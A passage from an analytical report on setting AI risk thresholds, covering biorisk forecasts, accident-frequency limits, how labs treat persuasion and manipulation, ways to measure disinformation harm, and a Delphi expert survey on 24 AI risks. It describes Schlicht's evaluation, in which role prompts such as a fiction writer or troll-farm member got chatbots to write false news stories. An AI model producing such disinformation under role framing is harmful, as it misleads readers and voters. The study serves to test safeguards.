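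Forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round of this survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament, reports a similar disagreement about the probability of human extinction from engineered pathogens. The median forecast was 0.01 percent among superforecasters and 1 percent among biorisk experts.

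Waiting to see whether an epidemic of this kind occurs will not settle such disagreements soon. If the true risk is 0.3 percent a year, the chance of ten years without one is 97 percent. If it is 1.5 percent, the chance is still 86 percent. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.13. Even a century without one would not rule out a risk of almost 3 percent a year at the usual 95 percent level.

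Nobody can check the final number, so the parts of an estimate that researchers can test matter more. They can repeat a laboratory trial with newer models or measure how often DNA suppliers catch suspicious orders. A company can then set its threshold in terms of one of these results, as Righetti does with his 10 percentage points.

Companies have also responded to the lack of evidence by applying safeguards before confirming that a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its High level for biology, but it applied the safeguards anyway. Anthropic took the same precaution at its lower biological level with Claude Opus 4. This avoids treating an unknown risk as zero. It also makes the biological threshold stricter than a cyber threshold that applies only after a model has demonstrated the ability.

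### Limits for the frequency of large accidents

Even a reliable figure for expected deaths would not distinguish ten deaths every year from a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. Many safety regulators do distinguish them, by setting a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. These limits can be drawn as a line on a frequency–number diagram, with deaths on the horizontal axis and yearly frequency on the vertical axis.

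Koessler and colleagues give the Dutch nuclear industry as an example. Its limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of

1 in 100,000 / N²

N is 1 for 10 deaths, 10 for 100 deaths and 100 for 1,000 deaths. The last column of the table shows the limit if the probability were divided by N instead of N², which would keep expected deaths the same for every size of accident.

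| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit per year | Expected deaths a year at the Dutch limit | Limit if each death counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1 in 10 million |

Each time the number of deaths in an accident rises tenfold, the Dutch limit allows a tenth as many expected deaths, so it is stricter about large accidents than a limit on expected deaths would be.

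For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the British limits for transporting dangerous substances set a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. A risk of 1 in 10 million would be well within the acceptable range under the British limits but 100 times the unacceptable level under the Swiss ones. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the activities covered. Still, a company that wanted to apply an established limit to AI could choose between values that differ by a factor of 100,000.

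### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

Supporters of extra strictness can argue that a disaster does harm that the number of deaths doesn't capture. An epidemic can overwhelm hospitals, so that people die of other illnesses, close schools and damage the economy for years. A society can usually recover from many small accidents spread over time, but may not recover from a single very large one. Koessler and colleagues also think it prudent to keep a larger margin of safety where harm is more serious and harder to reverse. This argument applies especially to biology, where the estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

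One can argue that each death should count equally, however many people die in the same event, because dying is just as bad for each of them. Suppose a regulator can spend the same money to prevent either ten expected deaths from common accidents or five from rare disasters. If it chooses the disasters because of their size, it accepts five more expected deaths. On this view, the regulator should add harms such as closed schools and overwhelmed hospitals to the estimate separately. Giving extra weight to deaths in large disasters would only approximate those harms, and could count them twice if the estimate already includes them.

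The Dutch formula also gives strange results when extended to epidemics. It allows an accident with 1,000 deaths only one ten-thousandth of the probability it allows one with 10 deaths. If the limits mark equally serious risks, one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as 10,000 accidents that kill 10 people each, or 100,000 in total. By the same reasoning, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would be as bad as 100 million accidents that kill 10 people each, or a billion in total. Probably no one believes this, so a formula that seems reasonable for a nuclear plant can't simply be extended to pandemics.

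The case for some extra weight remains strong where a disaster would cause lasting damage, but it doesn't support any particular exponent. The choice of exponent may matter little for biological risk alone. The Dutch limit, extended to 100,000 deaths, would be 1 in 10 trillion a year, and the limit that counts deaths equally would be 1 in a billion. The increase of 1.2 percentage points in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey would exceed both by a factor of more than ten million. Both limits come from rules for the nuclear industry, but the increase would exceed even a much looser limit for AI under either approach.

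The choice matters far more when someone compares biological attacks with cyberattacks. Suppose one model adds a cyberattack each year that kills ten hospital patients, and another adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Each adds ten expected deaths a year. If each death counts equally, the two models are equally dangerous. Under the squared rule, the model that adds the epidemic risk is 10,000 times worse.

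A regulator could avoid choosing an exponent by setting separate limits on the added yearly probability of, for example, more than 50, more than 10,000 and more than 100,000 deaths. It would also avoid having to estimate the average size of an epidemic, which depends heavily on the most extreme cases. But it would still be judging how much worse a large disaster is than a small one when it set the ratios between the limits.

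## Disinformation and the attempts to measure its harm

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about disinformation, without an agreed unit for measuring its harm. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers that could hold up a release. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

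Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible route from the AI capability to severe harm
- tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm
- the harm could be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm
- nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools available in 2021
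- the harm is felt at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It sets usage rules, investigates misuse, and supports standards and state laws on labelling AI content.

The fifth criterion excludes most disinformation almost by definition. If false claims reduce trust in elections over ten years, the harm is gradual and people can still try to repair it. The second criterion is a weaker reason for removal, because OpenAI had already tested persuasion against preset thresholds when it rated GPT-4o. However, that test measured changes of opinion, which may not correspond to severe harm.

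The same framework created research categories for dangers that don't yet meet the five criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there and could have done the same with persuasion, but it left persuasion off this list too. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and replied that the need for a response from society doesn't excuse the company from making its own. He pointed to the 2023 definition of critical persuasion, which describes a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm, even if the chatbots of 2025 could not.

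Others defended the decision. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through terms of service. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a less clearly defined danger than help with a biological weapon. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its usage rules.

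Google DeepMind's new level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) said the level applies its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people, and promised more work on measurement. The company therefore set the threshold before it had a settled way to measure the harm. As with its cyber threshold, it gives no number for "severe".

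OpenAI has since had to return to the subject, because the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and California's SB 53, lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The code calls for measurable tiers, but the framework sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The framework is only the public summary of what OpenAI gives the EU, so the full version may contain more.

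### Capacity to persuade

Persuasion is the easiest part of disinformation to test before a release. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a political statement, let them talk to a model, ask again, and compare the change with the change in a control group.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models change political opinions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more so. Tailoring the arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less.

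These results make it harder to set a threshold. A company that tests only its standard chatbot may underestimate what a disinformation campaign could achieve by giving the model better instructions or, if the campaign has the weights, by training it further. The most persuasive models also made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. However, a persuasion score doesn't measure how much of the effect came from false claims.

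### Why an attitude shift is not yet a harm

Persuasion tests measure how well a model changes people's opinions, and those changes may be good, bad or neither. A model that talks parents into vaccinating their children gets the same score as one that is equally good at talking them out of it. Biological and cyber tests also have this problem, since defenders use hacking skills too, but it is milder because a successful attack is clearly harmful.

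The effect may also fade or never change how people vote. In the study that OpenAI used to rate GPT-4o's voice version, the effect had almost disappeared after a week. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of the effect of some conversations remained after a month. Participants in experiments agree to read or talk, whereas voters can ignore a campaign's messages. Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found minimal persuasive effects.

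A chatbot can change voters' minds without changing who wins an election. Suppose 10 million people vote, a campaign gets 100,000 of them to talk to its chatbot, and 2 percent of those switch from one candidate to the other. Those 2,000 switched votes change the margin by 4,000, or 0.04 percent of the votes cast, which would change the winner only if the election were extremely close.

If disinformation does decide an election, assessors still have to judge how bad that is. Supporters of the two candidates will disagree about whether the new result is worse. Assessors can avoid taking sides by treating the deception itself as the harm, since voters have been cheated whoever wins. This is reasonable, but it gives them no way to compare 2,000 deceived voters with a $2 million theft.

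### Estimates in money and deaths

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary et al., 2026), a joint study published by the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, cites an estimate that online scams and cyber-enabled fraud cost the British economy about £14.7 billion a year. This appears to put a price on at least one kind of disinformation.

The figure can't be used to estimate the cost of AI disinformation. It covers fraud committed with and without AI, and doesn't show how much would have happened anyway. Individuals lose only about £1.3 billion a year to payment fraud and scams, less than a tenth of the total, so the figure also depends heavily on what is counted. Anterola and colleagues' $67.9 billion estimate of cyber harm already includes organised fraud as one of its high-volume crimes, so a company that added a separate cost for disinformation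 scams could count the same losses twice.

Fraud is also an unusual form of disinformation, because each victim loses a sum that a bank can record. Of the 112 pieces of content in the British study, 71 covered politics and only one covered scams. Measuring disinformation's harm by fraud losses would leave out most of what people fear from it.

Deaths are even harder to attribute. In 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, came across the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg's false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, and changed the country's health policy. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) later estimated that more than 330,000 people died because the government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. They compared the number of people who received treatment with the number a feasible programme could have reached, and multiplied the difference by the benefit of the drugs.

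This is a careful estimate of the deaths caused by the policy, but attributing all of them to the false theory requires assuming that Mbeki would otherwise have introduced the feasible programme on time. He might have delayed it for other reasons, or found another theory to justify the delay. The case is also of little use for setting thresholds for typical disinformation, since hardly anyone in South Africa had heard of the theory and its effect came through one powerful reader.

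Errors in estimating the harm multiply when many readers are involved. Suppose a million people see a false claim about a medicine, 10 percent believe it, 1 percent of the believers stop their treatment, and 1 percent of those die, for a total of ten deaths. If each of the three percentages could be three times too high or too low, the true number could lie between 0.4 and 270. Analysts of cyberattacks rely on similar chains of estimates, but they can check the result against recorded losses. Death records don't allow the same check for disinformation, because they don't show which claims the patient believed.

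### An expected-harm score from the 2024 election

Graded scales rate harm in points instead of dollars or deaths. Schlicht (2024), in *Evaluating the propensity of generative AI for producing harmful disinformation*, used such a scale to test three AI systems two months before the American presidential election. He took 50 claims that fact-checkers had rated false, half about health and half about politics, and asked each system to write a convincing news story for each claim. He made every request in four roles, ranging from a fiction writer to a member of a Russian troll farm, which gave 600 responses.

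A refusal or an accurate answer scored zero. A response that repeated the false claim scored one point, with another point each if it lacked a disclaimer, added the name of a known person, or added the name of a known organisation. The maximum was therefore four. Schlicht then calculated

E[H] = p × H

where p is the share of requests that produced disinformation and H the average score of that disinformation.

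| System | Share producing disinformation | Average harm score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 2.94 | 2.03 |
| Gemini | 36% | 1.96 | 0.70 |
| Copilot | 29% | 2.44 | 0.70 |

The systems could usually recognise the claims as false. When Schlicht simply asked whether they were true, he got a wrong answer only once in 150 questions. The role made a large difference. The fiction writer got disinformation in 69 percent of cases and the troll-farm member in 16 percent. Company policy also affected the results. Google had restricted election topics, and Gemini produced disinformation for 6 percent of the political requests but 65 percent of the health requests.

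Companies have since replaced all three models, so the study is now useful for its method, which is cheap, works before release and can detect weak safeguards. For instance, a company could set a limit of 1.0, under which Copilot and Gemini would have passed and GPT-4o would have been held back.

The limit would have no clear meaning, though, because the points are given for features of a text, not for its effect on anyone. A missing disclaimer adds as many points as the false claim itself, although a propagandist can delete a disclaimer in seconds. The tie between Copilot and Gemini also depends on these weights. If every false story counted equally, Copilot would be rated safer, at 0.29 against 0.36.

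The ranking of the claims by expected harm shows the same weakness. A false quotation in which the head of the hardware chain Lowe's tells conservatives to shop elsewhere ranked second of 50. A false story that Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate, had been involved in a hit-and-run ranked 46th. The ranking reflects how readily the systems wrote each story and which names they added, not how much damage the story could do.

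Unlike the formula that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks, Schlicht's has no term for the number of attempts, so a model would get the same score however widely propagandists used it. Schlicht notes later evidence that AI-assisted influence operations had a limited effect on the 2024 elections. GPT-4o was widely used at the time, so its high score did not mean visible damage.

### A harms checklist applied to 112 real cases

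Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied AI-generated, or possibly AI-generated, content that had already spread. They applied a checklist to 112 fact checks of such content that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. Under the checklist, a false belief counts as harmful only if it could lead to a real injury to someone's interests.

| Question, in order | Cases ruled out | Cases left |
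|---|---|---|
| Is the claim false in a way that matters? | 17 | 95 |
| Could acting on it have a serious consequence? | 19 | 76 |
| Did enough people believe it? | 24 | 52 |
| Could the believers act on it, and might they want to? | 6 | 46 |

An AI image of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in American custody failed at the first question, because American forces had in fact detained him. An image of the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak in a hospital bed failed at the second, because he faced no election and the worst likely result was misplaced sympathy. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had 1.8 million views but failed at the third, because most commenters recognised it as fake. A fake picture of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower on fire failed at the last, because people in Dubai could see that it was false and people elsewhere could do nothing about it.

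The 46 remaining cases, 41 percent of the total, had the potential for harm in at least one of eight fields, including unrest, abuse, fraud, health and political attitudes. One was an image of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital, although no such attack had taken place. Elon Musk shared the image, which received more than 1.7 million views.

The study gives a strong reason not to measure harm by audience size. Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, and more than half of these had little or no potential for consequences. A fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to another party had about 2,000 views but came up in Prime Minister's Questions.

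Fact-checkers choose claims that are widely shared or likely to matter, so the 41 percent can't be generalized to all AI disinformation. They were certain of AI's involvement in only 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. More importantly, the study measures potential harm, not actual harm. One case was an AI image that appeared to show a victim of the 2025 Bondi Beach shooting having fake blood applied to his face. Under the checklist, the abuse that the image provoked could have damaged his health, but there was no evidence that it had.

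The checklist also does not measure harms on a common scale. The 46 cases had 78 potential consequences, of which 39 would affect all or much of society, ten a particular group, eight individuals in general and one a specific person. For the other 20, the researchers could not tell how many people would be affected. They record severity and duration only in some cases, and have no rule for deciding whether one potential riot is worse than ten potential frauds.

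To use the checklist for a release, a company would have to apply it to content that doesn't exist yet. It could ask testers to produce the kinds of claim that passed all four questions and see how much the model helps. But whether people believe a claim and can act on it depends on events at the time. A false story about an attack by migrants, produced with the same model, is more dangerous in a week of riots than in a quiet one.

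### The dispute over the size of the problem

Researchers disagree about whether disinformation does much harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe three schools of thought that formed after the 2016 elections. The first holds that false information strongly influences opinion and behaviour, and some versions of this view attribute the victories of Donald Trump in the United States and Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines to it. The second holds that false information does little beyond creating false beliefs. The third, whose view is shared in the British study, holds that particular claims have serious effects in particular circumstances.

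*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the effects are limited because most people see little false content online, and exposure is concentrated in a small group who already hold extreme views and look for such content. If so, cheaper AI content mostly gives this group more of what it already has. Full Fact's figures fit either view. Content with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24 percent of its fact checks in the study period, up from 8 percent a year earlier, but an increase in false content doesn't necessarily mislead more people.

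Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) took the opposite view in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. Those who stress slow damage point to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which followed months of false claims about a stolen election. On this view, averages are misleading because a small, committed minority can do serious damage to an institution. Experiments also show that people find a claim more believable after hearing it repeatedly, even if it is highly implausible. An experiment that shows people one message and questions them the same day can't detect an effect that builds up over years.

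Evidence on such long-term effects is scarce. Foos and Bischof (2021) studied Merseyside, where many people stopped buying the tabloid newspaper The Sun after its false reporting of the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. Attitudes to the European Union then became less hostile there than in comparable areas. This suggests that years of media exposure can shift opinion on a major political question. However, the study concerns all of the newspaper's hostile coverage of the EU, much of which was not false, and reading the same newspaper every day is quite different from seeing scattered AI videos.

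Falling trust isn't a clear measure of disinformation's harm either. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) found that alarming messages about disinformation make people less satisfied with democracy and more willing to restrict speech. Trust could therefore fall because people encounter false content or because they keep hearing warnings about it, and these two causes would require opposite policies.

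The British checklist doesn't resolve this, because a case passes only if earlier research shows that similar claims have caused similar effects. Someone who doubts the research on political attitudes will doubt the political cases among the 46, but may still accept those about fraud or fake medicine. The limited-effects school has the better evidence about single messages and votes. Its methods were not designed to detect slow damage, so its evidence is much less reassuring about that.

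### The options for a threshold-setter

A company or regulator can leave disinformation out of its release thresholds, as OpenAI does. This keeps the thresholds focused on harms that most people agree are disasters, and a company doesn't have to decide which political effects are bad. However, even an extreme result on a persuasion test would not trigger the formal process. Requiring harm to be immediate also excludes slow damage, whose seriousness is disputed, without any evidence for doing so.

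One proxy for the harm of disinformation is how persuasive a model is compared with skilled humans. Companies can measure this before release, and other laboratories can repeat the test. But a threshold based on it would restrict models for being good at honest argument, and no estimate of harm supports any particular cut-off. Companies would also have to test versions of the model trained and instructed to persuade, or the score would be too low. A proxy works best as a trigger for closer scrutiny, because a false alarm then leads to an investigation rather than a cancelled release.

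Grading the harm comes closer to measuring what people care about. The British checklist distinguishes a fake supercar from a fake attack on a hospital, which a persuasion score can't do. But grading requires trained judges, and an independent review by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison warned that such complex judgements could lead to inconsistent findings. Grades also can't be used in an expected-harm calculation unless someone decides how much worse each grade is than the one below.

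The remaining option is to govern disinformation without measuring its harm. Koessler and colleagues describe rules from other industries that work this way, such as a duty to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable or to use the best available technology. For AI, that could mean banning political impersonation, investigating misuse and marking AI content. Marks already help to some extent. Fact-checkers found watermarks in 36 of the 112 British cases, though 13 of these were detectable only with a special tool, and few members of the public know about or use such tools. The drawback of this approach is that outsiders can check whether a company took the measures but not whether they were enough.

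For a model behind a public interface, combining this last option with a persuasion test is probably the most sensible approach, since the company can watch for misuse and tighten its rules when it finds some. This approach fails for downloadable weights because the company cannot monitor users or withdraw access, and users can avoid adding watermarks. The company therefore has to decide how to handle disinformation from such a model before release, with weaker evidence than it has for biological or cyber harms.

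## The Delphi study that rated 24 AI risks on one severity scale

Experts can compare disinformation with biological and cyber harms by rating them all on one severity scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks this way. The panel judged that 18 of the risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new measures.

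### How the study worked

A Delphi study is a survey in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous answers. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025. Before the later rounds, the experts saw charts of earlier ratings and the panel's written explanations for them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The researchers took their 24 risks from a taxonomy that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The taxonomy puts biological weapons and cyberattacks into one category, "weapons & cyberattacks", together with autonomous weapons and explosives, so the results can't show whether experts consider biological attacks more severe than cyberattacks.

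Disinformation falls into several categories. "Disinformation & influence" covers deliberate campaigns as well as surveillance and censorship. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently. "Loss of consensus reality" covers personalised misinformation that leaves people without a shared set of facts.

Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. 84 said they knew about weapons and cyberattacks, 96 about disinformation and influence, and 71 about false information. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective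 efforts to reduce the risks.

### Deaths, dollars and democracy on one scale

The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment and privacy. The table paraphrases three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities and limited misinformation |
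| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermined institutions |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Institutions break down, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

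The harms in each row are meant to be about equally bad. An authoritarian takeover, for example, is in the same row as a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues concede that harms in the same row may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than with one million.

The financial loss treated as equivalent to one casualty also changes along the scale. Dividing the lowest financial loss at each level by the lowest number of casualties gives $1 million per casualty at levels 3 and 4, but $100,000 at level 5.

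No level in the financial column covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Catastrophic losses originally began at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey thought this was too low, since some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The researchers raised the minimum to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion. One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in between.

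The severity scale's column on democratic norms puts widespread misinformation campaigns at level 2, while its column on harmful content puts nationwide disinformation at level 4. The minimum financial loss for level 4 is 10,000 times that for level 2. Two experts who expected the same campaign could therefore rate it very differently, depending on which column they read.

The panel's comments suggest that this happened. One expert wrote that democratic norms seemed the most relevant column for disinformation. Another gave almost no probability to the two lowest severity levels because the expert believed AI disinformation had already led to deaths in Russia and Ukraine.

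There was similar confusion over cyberattacks. One panellist read the $100 billion limit as a five-year total, or $20 billion a year, and concluded that attacks using AI had already exceeded it. On that reading, AI would need to account for only 4 percent of the $500 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues assume for cybercrime. Their estimate for public access to a single model, $67.9 billion a year, would pass the limit in about 18 months. A panellist thinking of one enormous attack could accept all these figures and still give a low probability.

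### Results for weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons & cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
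| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems have abilities such as deception, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, whether or not a person misuses them. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

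Disinformation and influence was not rated among the five most severe risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, its chance of catastrophe was between 5 and 10 percent, since all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent and only five others exceeded 10 percent.

The intervals in the table describe uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers varied far more. If all 84 people who claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. With an average of 21 percent, some experts must have answered above 50 percent and many others well below the average to produce that spread. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Different readings of the scale may explain part of the disagreement.

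The paper gives severity ratings for the panel as a whole and does not break them down by profession or region. Readers can still compare specialists with the full panel, because all 272 experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 percent). Some risks ranked very differently on the two measures. Overreliance on AI was eighth by concern but 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale misses something they care about.

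The study's estimate that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has attracted the most attention. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' public summary, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance over five years as intolerable. But the paper also calls 10 percent a descriptive reference level and warns that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it, so the count of 18 is less informative than the probabilities behind it.

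### The expected-severity score

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart from the research group at MIT that helped run the study, reduces each set of five probabilities to one number. It multiplies each level by its probability and adds the results:

Expected severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

In the group's example, a risk has a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent of minor harm, 30 percent of substantial harm, 15 percent of severe harm and 5 percent of catastrophic harm. Multiplying each probability by its severity level, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a score of 2.55.

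The average severities in the results table are scores of this kind. MIT's *Severity & Concern* describes charts that can rank risks by these scores.

The numbers 1 to 5 are ranks, so multiplying them by probabilities, as in the formula for expected harm, assumes that each step up the scale adds the same amount of harm. The step from severe to catastrophic would then be no bigger than the step from negligible to minor, which is implausible given how the levels are described.

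The assumption can reverse a ranking. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, and another has a 40 percent chance of level 5 harm and a 60 percent chance of level 1 harm. The first risk scores 3.0. The second scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, so it looks less serious.

Now suppose each level is ten times as bad as the one below, so the five levels represent 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of harm. The certain harm is 100 units. The gamble's expected harm is 0.4 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 1, or about 4,000 units, 40 times as much. The steps between levels are even larger in the study's financial column. At the lowest loss for each level, the certain harm costs $1 million and the gamble has an expected cost of about $40 billion, 40,000 times as much.

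Averaging ranks on such a scale is like averaging the number of zeros in sums of money. For $10 and $100,000, which have one zero and five, the average is three zeros, or $1,000, but the true average is about $50,000. The method gives too little weight to the largest outcomes, which matter most when the danger is a rare disaster.

This affects the study's own results, in which weapons and cyberattacks score 3.49 and false information scores 3.44. The scores are nearly the same, but the chance of catastrophe is 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8 percent for false information. If a catastrophe is valued at its minimum loss of $100 billion, those chances amount to expected losses of $21 billion and $12.8 billion, so the expected loss from weapons and cyberattacks would be about 1.6 times as large. Including the lower severity levels, each also valued at its minimum loss, would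 hardly change this ratio.

The score also understates what safeguards could achieve. Under pragmatic mitigations, average severity fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk, but the chance of catastrophe fell by more than 40% for weapons and cyberattacks and by more than half for competitive dynamics.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Researchers identified such problems long before the Delphi study. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The colour of each cell shows how urgently the risks in it need attention. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that these matrices can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He found that a typical matrix can correctly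 and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

Level 4 of the Delphi scale covers both an attack that kills 100 people and one that kills 900,000, so two harms with the same rating can differ greatly in size.

Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe. In that case, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Fraud and engineered epidemics fit this pattern closely.

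The Delphi study avoids part of this criticism because experts gave probabilities for all five levels instead of placing each risk in one cell. But MIT FutureTech brings some of the problem back by charting expected severity against the chance of substantial or worse harm, and it describes risks in the upper right as needing immediate attention. The certain level 3 harm in the earlier example would score 3.0 and 100 percent. The gamble would score lower on both axes, at 2.6 and 40 percent, even though it is far more dangerous on any plausible reading of the levels.

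Defenders of simple scales usually reply that they need a quick way to sort risks before studying them closely, and that precise figures often don't exist. A widely understood rough ranking may also be more useful than a complicated model that nobody checks. Cox himself recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements built into them.

Saeri and colleagues make a similar case for their scale. They needed a way to compare very different harms, and they decided against adding another level because it would have made a long survey more demanding without adding much precision.

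These replies are convincing for separating trivial risks from serious ones, but much weaker for comparing the most serious risks with one another, as a company does when it decides whether its biological and cyber thresholds are equally strict. The top five scores differ by only 0.05 points, too little to support any ranking among them.

The study's data are public, so anyone can replace the severity ranks with other values. For example, a reader who thinks each level is ten times as bad as the last can recalculate every score. But the probabilities would still depend on how each expert interpreted the levels.

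### Who was on the panel

The researchers looked for people with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They recruited through invitations, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. Those who did may well have been more worried about AI than those who did not.

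About 45 percent of the experts who named an employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at leading AI companies. Among those who gave a region, 79 percent came from Europe or North America. The average expert claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks, so "expertise" sometimes meant general familiarity. One question covered both weapons and cyberattacks, so malware and pathogen specialists would have answered it even though each knew only part of the subject.

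Some panellists had also written other work on AI thresholds. Many panellists became co-authors of the paper, and its author list includes Stephen Casper, Krystal Jackson and Malcolm Murray, who each led a study of AI misuse described earlier. The results are therefore not a fully independent check on that work.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to rate 24 technical risks. They acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They also report that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is a loose check, since it would allow a true figure of about 2 percent where the panel estimated 21 percent.

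The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey gives a lower figure for part of the same danger. Its forecast for a human-caused epidemic, if AI matched top virologists, is 1.5 percent a year, or about 7 percent over five years. Such an epidemic could be only a tenth as deadly as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale. The Delphi figure of 21 percent also covers cyber losses and other weapons, and it is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise. Using it as an estimate of biological risk alone would therefore probably overstate what most experts believe.

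### Risks counted more than once

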